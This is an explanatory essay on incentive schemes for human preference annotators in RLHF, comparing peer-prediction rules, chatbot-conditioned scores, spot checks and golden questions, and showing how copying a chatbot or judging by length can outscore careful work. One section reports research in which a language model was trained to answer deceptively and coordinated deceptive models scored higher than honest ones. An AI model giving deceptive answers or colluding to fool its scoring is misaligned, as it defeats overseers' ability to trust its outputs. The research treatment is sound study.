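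Honesty is still an equilibrium under this scheme. If all the other annotators read carefully, a lone copier matches them only by chance and earns nothing, so a crowd that starts out conscientious might stay that way. But even if reading takes no effort, copying pays better once more than about 21 percent of an annotator's peers copy, which in a group of ten means two of the other nine.

Dasgupta and Ghosh show that if each item has even a tiny chance of reaching a reliable annotator, full effort by everyone is essentially the only equilibrium. Their result assumes that effortless labels are coin flips, which earn nothing whoever the peer is. If unreliable annotators copy instead, then at these accuracies about 79 percent of an annotator's peers would have to be reliable before careful reading paid better than copying.

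These figures also assume that the chatbot's answer is unrelated to what careful people prefer, which favors the scheme. If the chatbot matches the considered preference on more than about 76 percent of pairs, an annotator who copies it agrees with careful annotators more often than they agree with each other. Copying then pays better even if everyone else is careful, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium. The principal might be content with labels this accurate, but it could get them directly from the chatbot for far less money.

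In a section on "unintended signals", Shnayder and colleagues observe that students could grade essays by length, or by average syllables per word, and might earn more that way. Their condition for ruling this out is that the intended signal must produce a higher score than the best possible score from any alternative. With two labels, the highest possible score is 0.5, which requires perfect agreement on equally common labels. Annotators who compare word counts exactly will reach 0.5 if the longer response comes first half the time, so annotators who judge the responses carefully would have to agree perfectly to match them.

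### Why a better formula doesn't help

Two impossibility results suggest that a more sophisticated payment rule would not avoid these problems. Both rely on the fact that the principal must pay the same amount for the same table of labels.

The first is the result from Kong and Schoenebeck, mentioned earlier, about annotators who all swap their labels. The proof is short. Suppose that some rule guaranteed honest annotators strictly more than swappers, even though the principal knew nothing about how preferences are distributed. Imagine one world in which people prefer the long answer 70 percent of the time, and a mirror-image world in which they prefer the short answer 70 percent of the time. Honest reports in either world are indistinguishable from swapped reports in the other, so they must earn the same. Therefore

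$$\text{honest}_1=\text{swapped}_2<\text{honest}_2=\text{swapped}_1<\text{honest}_1$$

and honest annotators in the first world would have to earn less than themselves.

By itself, this result poses little threat. Kong and Schoenebeck call swapping unnatural and risky, since everyone would have to coordinate on it, and it takes as much effort as honest reporting. But a cheap signal such as response length saves effort, and annotators can coordinate on it without communicating because everyone can see which response is longer.

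Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, proved the corresponding results for signals that take little effort to observe. Their main example is students grading each other's essays, who can see length, formatting and the frequency of grammatical errors at a glance. They consider every payment rule that uses only the annotators' reports, works for any group of three or more, and requires no knowledge of how the signals are distributed. Nearly all the rules in the literature qualify. Two exceptions are Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser's, which requires knowing the distribution in advance, and Prelec's, which requires infinitely many annotators.

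Their first theorem is that no such rule can guarantee that careful honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, where "best-paid" means that, compared with any other equilibrium, nobody earns less and somebody earns more. Suppose F and G are two patterns of signals that annotators would report honestly under the rule if they had nothing else to report, and that F pays everyone at least as much as G and pays somebody more. Careful reading could produce signals in pattern G while a glance produces signals in pattern F. Annotators would then be better paid if they all reported what they saw at a glance than if they all reported their careful judgments. The principal can't correct for this because it receives only the labels. If no two patterns are related in this way, careful honesty is never better paid in this sense than honestly reporting a glance, so it still isn't the best-paid equilibrium.

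The second theorem accounts for the effort of reading, and its proof is even simpler. Suppose the careful and cheap signals follow the same pattern, like the considered preference and the length cue that produced identical tables of labels earlier. Annotators earn the same whichever signal they report, but only the careful one requires the effort of reading. Every annotator is therefore better off when they all report the cheap signal than when they all report the careful one. If the two signals are unrelated, no annotator wants to be the only one to go back to reading, because their labels would then be unrelated to everyone else's.

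Both theorems show only that such workplaces can exist. Where the cheap signals are weak or people share few of them, careful, honest work may well pay best, and Gao and colleagues describe this as a matter of luck. Preference labelling doesn't look like such a case. Annotators can see length and layout immediately, can easily use a chatbot, and often disagree even when they are careful.

The principal could also use advance knowledge of what careful labels look like, but this helps only if copiers can't easily imitate them. If it knows that careful annotators agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, it could catch naive copiers by refusing to pay for 96 percent agreement. Copiers can get around this by lowering their agreement. If each of them flips a coin on about 48 percent of pairs and submits the chatbot's answer on the rest, any two will agree on 62.5 percent. A crowd made up entirely of these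 copiers would produce the same table as a careful crowd, and would earn the same under any rule that uses only reports.

### A payment rule built for comparisons

Another limitation of the multi-item scores is that they assume the items are interchangeable before anyone looks at them, and preference comparisons that share a response are not. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, base a payment rule on this connection and name RLHF as one of its uses.

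The rule requires at least three responses to the same prompt. One annotator compares A with B, a second compares C with B, and a third compares C with A. Write +1 if an annotator prefers the first response named and −1 otherwise. The first annotator's payment is

$$s_1s_2-s_1s_3$$

which is a bonus for agreeing with the second annotator and a penalty for agreeing with the third. An annotator who prefers A to B has some evidence that A is good and B is weak. They should therefore expect C to beat B more often than it beats A, so the second annotator is more likely than the third to share their +1. The same reasoning works in reverse for an annotator who prefers B.

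This depends on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if a majority prefer A to B and a majority prefer B to C, an even larger majority prefer A to C. The Bradley–Terry model behind most reward models has this property. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, and that it pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy, except the one in which everyone swaps the labels. They also show that when the others are honest, an annotator maximises the expected payment by giving the answer most likely to make the three comparisons fit into a single ranking.

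Comparisons by length always fit a single ranking. Suppose that A, B and C have different lengths, with every order equally likely, and that all three annotators choose the longer response. The first annotator receives 2 points when C's length falls between the other two, which happens a third of the time, and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.67 points. If careful annotators share a considered ranking of the three responses but each gets a comparison wrong a quarter of the time, they average 0.17 points. Annotators who choose by length earn four times as much because people make fewer mistakes about length.

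Annotators who measure length exactly don't meet the test's original condition, because they are unanimous on every pair, so the majority for A over C can't be larger than the other two. But the proof needs only a weaker condition, which Chen and colleagues call uniform dominance. Whichever response the first annotator prefers, the second must be more likely than the third to give the same answer. Annotators who measure exactly do meet this one, with probabilities of two thirds and one third. Annotators who judge length by eye and make fewer mistakes when the gap is larger meet both conditions.

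Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they leave effort out of their model. They also assume that annotators have similar tastes, which they consider reasonable for judging the quality of language model responses but not for polarised topics such as politics. The frequent disagreements between annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 suggest that this assumption is optimistic for language model responses too.

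The researchers tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They selected people who were similar in age, sex and region and had spent more than five minutes on the task. With the real rankings, over 75 percent of people would have received a positive payment, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's answers with random ones. This is good evidence that the rule works on real preferences that only roughly fit the theory. But random answers are the easiest kind of lazy answer to penalise, because they match other people's only by chance.

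The principal also can't adjust the formula to penalise length without losing the guarantee. Chen and colleagues prove that if a payment based on the three labels makes honesty the best response whenever uniform dominance holds, it must be a rescaled version of theirs plus an amount that doesn't depend on the annotator's own label.

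## Scoring annotators with outside knowledge of the cheap signal

The impossibility results apply to a principal that has only the labels. A company that worries about annotators copying a chatbot's answers can give a chatbot the same pairs of responses to compare. The chatbot's answers are a sample of what an annotator who copies would submit, though they don't establish which response is better. The company can then check whether annotators agree with one another more than those answers would explain.

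### Comparing only the pairs that a chatbot treats alike

Zhang and colleagues build a payment rule on this idea by changing one step of the correlated agreement score. They deduct points for matches on different pairs only when the principal's chatbot gave the same answer to both. The rule works as follows:

1. The principal runs a chatbot on the pairs and sorts them into two groups, according to whether the chatbot chose the first or the second response.
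2. For each pair that an annotator labelled, it picks a random peer who labelled the same pair, and awards a point if their labels match.
3. It picks another pair that the peer labelled, from the same group, and deducts a point if the annotator's label on the original pair matches the peer's label on this one.
4. It averages the points within each group, then combines the groups in proportion to their share of all pairs.

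Write $Z_q$ for the chatbot's answer on pair $q$ and $\hat X_{i,q}$ for annotator $i$'s label. The expected conditioned score of annotator $i$ with peer $j$ is

$$\sum_z P(Z=z)\left[P(\hat X_{i,q}=\hat X_{j,q}\mid Z_q=z)-P(\hat X_{i,q}=\hat X_{j,q'}\mid Z_q=Z_{q'}=z)\right]$$

This chatbot gave the same answer to the original pair and the other pair, so two people who copy it match equally often on both, and their points cancel out. If the labels have several grades, the principal decides which grades count as a match in the same way as before, but within each group.

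For honest annotators, the score measures the mutual information between their careful signals, conditional on the chatbot's answer:

$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Z)=\sum_z P(z)\sum_{a,b}\left|P(a,b\mid z)-P(a\mid z)P(b\mid z)\right|$$

The quantity between the bars is the difference between how often two annotators report $a$ and $b$ on the same pair and how often they would if their labels were unrelated. The sum is therefore zero if one annotator's labels give the principal no information about the other's beyond what the chatbot already provides. The conditioned score is half this sum because it counts only the excess matches, not the equal shortfall in mismatches.

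### The mixed crowd again

Suppose the principal knows exactly what the chatbot told the four copiers in the mixed crowd, and groups the response pairs by the chatbot's choice. Where the chatbot chose the first response, each copier reports "first" 98 percent of the time and departs from the chatbot's choice independently of the others. Two copiers therefore agree 96 percent of the time, whether the principal compares their labels on the same pair or on different pairs from the group, so they score zero. The six careful annotators' labels are unrelated to the chatbot's, so the grouping doesn't affect them and they still score 0.125.

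If the principal uses a different model that matches the copiers' model on 85 percent of pairs, the copiers' answers vary within each group. Where the principal's model chose the first response, a copier reports "first" only 84 percent of the time. Two copiers then give the same answer 73 percent of the time on different pairs but still 96 percent of the time on shared ones. They score 0.235, almost twice as much as two careful annotators.

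Even if the principal runs the right model, its answers don't account for all the agreement between copiers, because a chatbot doesn't always give the same answer twice. If the principal's run and each copier's run differ from the model's usual answer on 2 percent of pairs, two copiers score 0.036.

| What the principal conditions on | Two careful annotators | Two copiers | Share of peers who must copy before copying pays better |
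|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 | 0.461 | 21% |
| A model that matches the copiers' on 85% of pairs | 0.125 | 0.235 | 35% |
| A fresh run of the copiers' model | 0.125 | 0.036 | 78% |
| The exact answer behind the copiers' labels | 0.125 | 0 | Copying never pays |

The two models would have to match on about 93 percent of pairs before two careful annotators outscored two copiers. A principal that guesses the wrong chatbot can therefore do better than one that doesn't condition at all, but it can still end up paying copiers the most.

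Conditioning also lowers careful annotators' scores when the chatbot is good. If the chatbot matches the considered preference on 80 percent of pairs, two careful annotators score 0.08 instead of 0.125, because the principal no longer rewards agreement that could be predicted from the chatbot's choices. This is arguably what the principal wants, since without conditioning, a lone copier of this chatbot would earn more than the careful annotators around them. Conditioning reduces the copier's earnings to zero, but it does the same to an annotator who reads everything and sincerely shares the chatbot's taste on every pair.

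### How much the theorems protect

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees, and the stronger one requires the principal's sample to explain almost everything about the copiers' answers. Given the sample, a copier's answer must reveal almost nothing more about the truth. Given the sample and the truth, one copier's answer must reveal almost nothing about another's. A cheap signal is then little more than private noise, and mixing noise into a report can't make it more informative about anyone else's. Under these conditions, no strategy of any kind can beat careful honesty by more than

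$$(\epsilon+\epsilon_i+\epsilon_j)k^2+(\epsilon_i+\epsilon_j)k^3$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible labels, $\epsilon_i$ and $\epsilon_j$ bound how far the first condition fails for each annotator, and $\epsilon$ bounds how far the second fails.

This allowance grows quickly. With two labels and a failure of one percentage point in each place, it is 0.28, more than twice what careful annotators in the mixed crowd earn. The theorem guarantees them nothing unless the failures stay below half a percentage point. Because this is a worst-case bound, the score may still work well when the failures are larger, but real chatbots don't come close to meeting the conditions. The researchers had five language models judge 10,461 preference comparisons three times each, treating one run as the principal's sample and the others as copiers' answers. In every combination of models they tried, the copiers'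 answers remained more closely related than random labels would be.

If some of that relation remains, annotators may profit by combining their two signals. Zhang and colleagues prove this with an example. In it, each annotator's careful and cheap signals are related even when the truth is fixed, which violates an assumption of their model, but the problem doesn't depend on this error.

Suppose that within a group, careful annotators prefer the long answer on 80 percent of pairs. Any two of them both prefer the short answer on 12 percent of pairs, compared with 4 percent by chance, so they score 0.16. A leftover cheap signal, unrelated to their preferences, also favours the long answer on 80 percent of pairs, and it favours the short answer for both annotators on 11 percent. Annotators who report this signal score 0.14, less than if they report their own preferences. But if they report "short"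 whenever either their preference or the cheap signal favours it, they score 0.20. This scores higher because it makes the "short" label more common, and agreement on a rare label can exceed chance only slightly.

The weaker guarantee ignores such blends. It covers what Zhang and colleagues call naive strategies, in which an annotator reports the careful signal on some pairs and submits a guess or a chatbot's answer on the rest, without letting the careful signal influence the choice. For these, it is enough that careful annotators share more than copiers do once the principal has conditioned on its sample:

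$$I(X_i;X_j\mid Z)>\max\{I(Z_i;Z_j\mid Z),\ I(Z_i;X_j\mid Z)\}$$

Here $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are the annotators' own cheap signals. If the inequality holds, annotators score higher when they all work carefully and report honestly than under any combination of naive strategies. In the mixed crowd, the inequality holds when the principal uses the same model as the copiers, but fails when the principal's model agrees with theirs on only 85 percent of pairs.

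Zhang and colleagues consider blending impractical because it requires annotators to do the careful work first. That is fair for elaborate schemes, but less convincing for an annotator who reads every pair and asks a chatbot about the close calls, which seems a natural way to work. This annotator decides whether to copy the chatbot based on what they found by reading, so the weaker guarantee doesn't cover them.

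The weaker condition did much better in the tests. On the preference data, two people's labels shared more than two models' answers in 24 of 25 combinations. In the exception, the copiers and the principal all used GPT-4, and the copiers' answers shared 0.256 on the scale of the sum above, compared with 0.225 for the people's labels. Conditioning should work best when everyone uses the same model, and a principal might well face that situation if most annotators use the same popular chatbot. In all 25 combinations, the principal has a model that at least one of the copiers uses, so the tests don't cover two copiers who share a model that the principal lacks, which is the case where the score fails in the mixed crowd. The models are also old, and a newer one could be easier or harder to condition on.

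### More than one cheap signal

Conditioning on a chatbot's judgments doesn't stop annotators from earning a score by judging length, unless the chatbot also judges by length. Annotators who go by length and misjudge it one time in ten still score 0.32. The principal can also condition on length, but only if it thinks to do so.

If the principal doesn't know which model the copiers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest computing the score separately for each candidate model and keeping the lowest. Careful annotators should score reasonably well for every candidate, while copiers should score badly for at least one.

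Conditioning on a chatbot's answers works against an annotator who always copies that chatbot, but annotators who switch at random between two chatbots can get around it. Suppose that the two chatbots' answers are unrelated and that all the copiers switch in this way, with the usual 2 percent of errors. Whichever chatbot the principal conditions on, the agreement that comes from the other remains, and two copiers score 0.115, almost as much as two careful annotators. Grouping the pairs by both chatbots' answers at once brings the copiers' score back to zero, but each further cue at least doubles the number of groups. Ten cues with two values each would make 1,024 groups, far more than the 180 or so pairs that each annotator labelled in Zhang and colleagues' preference data.

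Zhang and colleagues add that copying matters less if each copier uses a different model, because the copiers then agree less and ordinary methods can flag them as outliers. This seems too hopeful, since Kohli's nine language models were together worth about two independent votes.

### Asking annotators what a hasty person would say

The principal could also learn about cheap signals from the annotators themselves. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) assumes that people who put in more effort know what people who put in less would say. For example, most people guess that Florida is the US state closest to Africa. Someone who has looked it up knows that the answer is Maine and that most people will guess Florida. A careful essay grader can likewise tell what grade a quick look at the grammar would suggest.

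Their rule therefore invites annotators to report the cheap signals alongside their own judgment. It then pays only for what each level of information adds to the levels below, using the same idea of comparing items whose cheap signals match.

In their example, graders can check an essay's length, writing and quality. Writing and quality are either both good or both bad in 80 percent of essays. Graders judge length perfectly, writing correctly 90 percent of the time and quality 70 percent. Measured with natural logarithms, a grader who checks only length and writing shares 0.919 units of information with a grader who reports all three. Reading for quality is most of the work but raises this only to 0.931, so an ordinary peer prediction payment would rise by about 1 percent. A rule that conditions on length and writing counts only the remaining information about the other grader's judgment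 of quality. The grader who skips quality has 0.0041 units of this, and the grader who reads for it has 0.0115, almost three times as much.

The ratio is much better, but the amounts are tiny, so the principal has to multiply them by a large number to compensate graders for the effort of reading. In the example, the cheapest weights that make reading worthwhile are about 424 for quality and 0.56 for writing. An error of 0.001 in the estimated information about quality would change a careful grader's total pay of 5 by 0.42. The principal would need many labels to keep such errors small.

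Kong and Schoenebeck suggest a simpler version that would suit preference labels well. The principal gives some annotators 15 seconds per item, expects careful work from the others, and pays the second group for the information their reports share beyond what the hasty reports contain. The hasty reports would capture whatever people notice at a glance, including cues the principal has never thought of.

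The assumption that careful annotators also learn the cheap signal fails when that signal is a chatbot's answer, because reading two responses carefully doesn't tell an annotator which one the chatbot would choose. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge that a similar problem arises when careless annotators coordinate on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. The conditioned score doesn't need this assumption, because the principal obtains the chatbot's answer directly.

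### One bit about the answers

Some outside knowledge is much easier to get but helps with a different problem. The method in *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) requires only information about whether the true answer is "yes" for more or less than half of the items. It treats a random peer's report as an unreliable answer key and corrects for the errors in that report.

Let $e_1$ be the chance that the peer is wrong when the truth is 1, and $e_0$ the chance when it is 0. If $S(q,y)$ is the score that report $q$ would earn against the truth $y$, the principal pays, when the peer reports 1,

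$$\frac{(1-e_0)\,S(q,1)-e_1\,S(q,0)}{1-e_1-e_0}$$

and uses the mirror-image formula when the peer reports 0. Suppose the peer is wrong a quarter of the time either way, and a correct label should earn one point. The annotator then receives 1.5 points for matching the peer and loses 0.5 for differing. A correct label matches three times in four and earns 1 point on average, while a wrong label matches one time in four and earns 0. These are the averages that a real answer key would have produced.

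The principal finds the error rates by counting how often one peer reports 1 on an item, how often two peers both do, and how often three all do. Three equations link these frequencies to the two error rates and the share of items whose true answer is 1. The equations have two solutions, one for honest annotators and one for annotators who all swap the labels, and the principal uses the single bit to choose between them.

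The method fails, however, if the true answer is 1 on exactly half of the items, which a company guarantees by shuffling which response appears first. The company would have to define the labels some other way, such as "newer model" and "older model", and know which one people prefer more often.

More importantly, the three equations assume a true answer and conditional independence, so copiers look accurate under this method, as they do under the Dawid–Skene model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that if annotators have "side information" to coordinate on, no mechanism can elicit honest predictions without access to the truth.

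### When annotators also write something

A label with two options contains at most one bit, so an annotator who copies has few chances to make a mistake. Written reasons contain much more information. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, extend peer prediction to text such as reviews of scientific papers. They give a language model one person's review and measure the probability it assigns to another person's review of the same paper. The first reviewer's score is the logarithm of that probability.

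A review that merely restates the paper's abstract would earn something under this rule, because it helps to predict the vocabulary of other reviews. A second version of the rule therefore puts the abstract, or another synopsis, in the prompt from the start:

$$\log P(\text{peer's review}\mid\text{own review, synopsis})$$

Restating the abstract no longer improves the prediction, so a superficial review scores no higher than a blank one. A careful review still scores higher than both.

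This result assumes that the synopsis contains everything a lazy reviewer would use and that the language model's predictions are close to the true probabilities. Lu and colleagues call the second assumption strong. If the predictions are off by a small amount $\epsilon$, a reviewer might gain up to $\epsilon$ in score by lying or slacking. The principal has to scale up the scores to make careful reviewing worth the effort, which scales up this gain too. In tests on reviews from a machine learning conference, human reviews scored higher on average than GPT-4's, which scored higher than GPT-3.5's. Including the synopsis increased the penalty for both models.

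A company could adapt this to preference labels by asking annotators to explain each choice in a sentence or two and using a chatbot's comparison of the two responses as the synopsis. The company would still have to guess what the annotators' chatbots wrote. An annotator could also choose the response by length and then write a thoughtful reason for it. The explanation would then score well without revealing that the label was based on length.

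### Peer prediction for models' own answers

Recent work applies peer prediction to the models themselves. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several language models answer a question. A separate model, often a much smaller one, then estimates how probable one model's answer is, with and without seeing another's. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ the answer to predict, the score is

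$$\log P(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P(A_t)$$

An answer earns a high score if it helps the small model predict the other answers. When all the models share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. When their beliefs differ, both results still hold approximately if the pool of models is large and varied.

The idea resembles Kong and Schoenebeck's hierarchy. In conference slides, Qiu and colleagues illustrate it with a circle of radius 1 that rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The smaller circle turns four times, though the obvious answer is three. Someone who knows the correct answer can guess that most people will say three, but someone who says three is unlikely to foresee that others will say four.

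In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, using the peer prediction scores in place of human preference labels to decide which answer in each pair was better. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the model computing the scores had only 135 million parameters. Small models that simply judged the answers did worse.

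This is strong evidence that agreement can expose false answers without an answer key, but weak evidence about preferences, because all 37,079 questions in the dataset have right answers. The researchers hid these answers from the scoring, then used them to check the results. The scores were also less reliable outside mathematics and science. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that prior beliefs differ more outside the sciences. If so, matters of taste should be harder still, since one person can prefer the short necklace answer and another the long one even when both know the same things.

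The method also has trouble with coordinated errors. In one test with four participants, it scored deceptive answers lower than honest ones when one participant was deceptive, but higher when two or three were. A much smaller scoring model did better, though its results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues propose adding people to the pool of models so that human preferences are represented. They haven't tested this, and they describe their current answers to collusion as heuristics. The rule would reward people for helping to predict the other answers in the pool, and a person who submitted a chatbot's answer might score very well, since the rest of the pool would be language models.

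## Auditing annotators one at a time

Peer prediction compares annotators with one another, so if they all copy one another, each is judged against the copied labels. A principal can avoid this by comparing each annotator with something the crowd can't change, such as a label from a person the principal trusts, the annotator's own earlier answer, or a pair whose answer the principal already knows. But each check measures care only if its assumption about careful labels holds, and for preference labels it often doesn't.

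### How often to spot-check

A trusted report is a label from an evaluator whom the principal assumes to be careful and honest. Gao and colleagues study the simplest way to use such reports. The principal obtains them for a random share of the annotator's pairs and pays the annotator for matching them. It pays a flat amount on all other pairs.

Reading takes effort on every pair but affects pay only on the pairs that the principal checks. If $c$ is the cost of reading, and $R_{\text{care}}$ and $R_{\text{cheap}}$ are the expected rewards on a checked pair for a careful and a cheap report, reading is worthwhile once the checking rate reaches

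$$\frac{c}{R_{\text{care}}-R_{\text{cheap}}}$$

Suppose that reading a pair takes effort worth 25 cents to the annotator, and that matching the trusted evaluator on a checked pair earns $8. In the mixed crowd, two careful people agree on 62.5 percent of pairs, while a careful person and a copier agree on 50 percent. If the evaluator is another careful person, a careful annotator therefore expects $5 per checked pair and a copier expects $4. With this $1 gap, the principal has to check 25 percent of pairs to make up for the effort of reading. An evaluator who always reported the shared considered preference would double the gap to $2 and halve the rate to 12.5 percent.

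The gap is smaller if the chatbot's answers are related to the considered preference. If they match it on about 70 percent of pairs, the gap is 25 cents and the principal has to check every pair. The principal then has a trusted label for every pair and doesn't need the annotator.

The principal could offer a larger bonus instead. At $80 a match, the share of pairs checked falls from 25 percent to 2.5 percent, and the expected bill stays the same because each match earns ten times as much but checks are a tenth as frequent. But someone who labels 100 pairs would then face two or three $80 checks, and would fail more than a third of them despite reading everything. Most people would want extra pay to accept that gamble. Gao and colleagues leave this cost out because they have in mind rewards such as grades, points and badges.

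No bonus is large enough to make careful work more rewarding than copying if the chatbot matches the considered preference on more than about 76 percent of pairs, the same threshold as under peer prediction. Gao and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that an annotator who expects a check would rather read. They also argue that if the low-effort signal were perfectly informative, the principal wouldn't want anyone to read. That argument is reasonable for essays with a definite quality, but less so for a company paying specifically for human opinions.

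The real gap may be small. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, each labeled by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and a model trained on the labels reached 65.7 percent accuracy on comparisons it hadn't seen. If the two figures are roughly comparable, an annotator who submitted that model's answers would match an expert about 6 points less often than another expert would. With the same bonus and cost of reading, the principal would have to check about 55 percent of pairs.

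### Why peer prediction doesn't reduce the number of checks

Gao and colleagues prove that paying a peer prediction score for unchecked pairs, instead of a flat amount, never reduces the number of trusted reports the principal needs and may increase it. Their proof covers nearly all the peer prediction rules in the literature.

With spot checks alone, the principal in the example had to check 25 percent of pairs. Suppose it now also pays $8 a point for correlated agreement on unchecked pairs. Annotators earn $3.69 on each of these pairs if everyone copies and $1 if everyone reads. The checks have to make up that difference as well as the cost of reading, so the principal has to check about 80 percent of pairs before annotators are better off all reading than all copying. It has to check 84 percent if a single annotator is to gain by reading while everyone else copies.

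The theorem applies whenever annotators would earn more in an equilibrium where everyone copies than in one where everyone is honest, if there were no checks and reading took no effort. To show that existing rules meet this condition, Gao and colleagues assume that all annotators see the same low-effort signal and that it indicates each label equally often. Spot checks alone also provide a stronger guarantee, because reading is then an annotator's best choice whatever the others do. The researchers had already used a grading system of this kind in a large class for three years.

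Gao and colleagues describe a 2015 proposal by Luca de Alfaro and others that needs fewer trusted reports. It arranges students in a tree. The teacher checks the top layer against trusted reports, and a peer prediction rule applies to the layers below. If students in the top layer have enough reason to be careful, so do those in the next layer, and so on down. For this to work, everyone must know which layer they are in. With preference labels, each layer would also need to agree with the one above it noticeably more often than a chatbot does.

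### Relabelling by an expert

A company may want to know how careful an annotator is before deciding whether to keep or pay them. Liu and colleagues assume that an annotator reads a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and flips a coin on the rest. An expert then relabels some of the pairs, and the chance that the two labels agree is

$$\frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2}$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average of $4(s-\tfrac12)(s_e-\tfrac12)$ over all pairs, where $s$ is the share of careful people who prefer the first response and $s_e$ is the chance that the expert does. It measures how clear the preferences are and how well the expert's preferences match those of careful people.

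This quantity is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 for the necklace pair if 60 percent of careful people prefer the long answer and the expert is a typical careful person. A fully careful annotator would agree with the expert 52 percent of the time and a coin-flipper 50 percent, so relabelling this pair gives almost no information about how careful the annotator is.

The experts who compared research reports agreed 71.4 percent of the time, so $\bar c$ is 0.428. At that level, an annotator who reads every pair agrees with the expert on 71.4 percent of them, and one who reads 80 percent of pairs agrees on 67.1 percent. The principal needs about 1,250 relabelled pairs to tell these two annotators apart with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction.

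Liu and colleagues calculate a more optimistic figure by finding the lowest error any test could achieve, even one given the exact share of people who prefer each response. On three of their four datasets, PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, experts would still have to inspect 100 to 500 labels per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, required far fewer because most of its pairs have a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a weekly assessment means inspecting a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labelling, and would then need a way to assess the experts.

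The principal also has to know $\bar c$ to convert an agreement rate into an estimate of care. Even then, the formula misjudges anyone whose low-effort answers aren't random guesses. An annotator who submitted the trained model's answers on the research reports, and so matched the expert 65.7 percent of the time, would appear to have read 73 percent of the pairs without having read any.

The formula can also misjudge careful annotators. It treats each careful label as an independent draw from the population, but a person's tastes persist from one pair to the next. An annotator who reads everything and likes detail will keep disagreeing with an expert who likes brevity, and so will look lazy.

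### Showing the same pair twice

Liu and colleagues' alternative avoids differences in taste by comparing annotators with themselves. The principal repeats some pairs later in the same person's work and counts how often the two labels agree. The chance of agreement is

$$\frac12+\frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

where $\delta$ measures how unstable a careful person's judgment is. Someone who reads everything agrees with their earlier label with probability $1-\delta/2$, while a coin-flipper does so half the time. The principal needs no expert, and it doesn't matter whether the annotator's taste is unusual.

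This check is more informative than expert relabelling if $1-\delta$ is larger than $\bar c$. Liu and colleagues expect it usually will be, because a committed annotator should be consistent over time. If careful people repeat their choice 95 percent of the time, about 110 repeated pairs are enough to distinguish an annotator who reads everything from one who reads 80 percent.

Evidence on how consistent people are is mixed. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale and later saw some of the pairs again in reversed order. No rating moved by more than one point. This is encouraging, but the annotators were not choosing the better response, and a one-point move near the middle of a preference scale can change which response wins.

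In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 comparisons again after three days and chose the same side 68 percent of the time. When their original preference was slight, they chose the same side in only 17 of 29 cases (59 percent). The sample is small, and participants could also answer "about the same", which lowers the rate compared with a forced choice. But if 68 percent is typical of careful people, $1-\delta$ is only 0.36, and repeating pairs is less informative than asking an expert.

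Copying a chatbot's answers is the more serious problem. If the chatbot gives the same answer each time, a copier in the mixed crowd repeats their own earlier label 96 percent of the time. The table compares the checks, using the trained model's 65.7 percent as the copier's rate of agreement with an expert.

| Check | Agreement, reads every pair | Agreement, reads 80% of pairs | Agreement, copier | Pairs needed to separate the two readers |
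|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert relabelling | 71.4% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 1,250 |
| Repeats, if careful people are 95% consistent | 95% | 86% | 96% | 110 |
| Repeats, if careful people are 68% consistent | 68% | 64.4% | 96% | 1,870 |

So an annotator who copies a consistent model does better on the repeat test than a careful annotator. A small experiment found the same pattern with news topics, where labels are more clear-cut than preferences. *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had a person and GPT-4o each label the same texts twice. The model's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.93 and the person's was about 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

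Chatbots aren't always so consistent. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on a benchmark of chatbot conversations gave the same judgment in all three runs in only 61.3 percent of cases. Two runs therefore agreed at most 74 percent of the time on average, not much more often than the people who judged pairs again after three days agreed with themselves. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to reliably reproduce the verdict from 50 runs. An annotator who asks an unstable chatbot again each time could therefore fail a consistency check. But annotators can save the first answer, and those who choose by response length don't have this problem.

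A principal could treat a rate of 96 percent as suspiciously high, but copiers can lower their rate by answering a few items at random, as they can under peer prediction. The rule would also penalise honest annotators who remember their earlier answers.

### Golden questions

A golden question is a pair whose answer the principal treats as known. The principal mixes golden questions with ordinary pairs and judges the annotator by how many golden questions they get right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements.

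The first requirement is that nearly all careful annotators would choose the same response. If they would split evenly on a pair, nobody can tell from a label whether the annotator read the responses. If 98 percent of them would choose the same response, someone guessing at random has a 50 percent chance of choosing it. With ten such questions and a pass mark of nine, a careful annotator passes 98 percent of the time and a random guesser 1 percent.

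Second, golden questions must look like the rest of the work, because annotators who can spot them will read those and skip the others. The traditional survey trick of inserting an instruction such as "please select the first option" has this weakness, and it performed worse than realistic golden questions in the researchers' trial.

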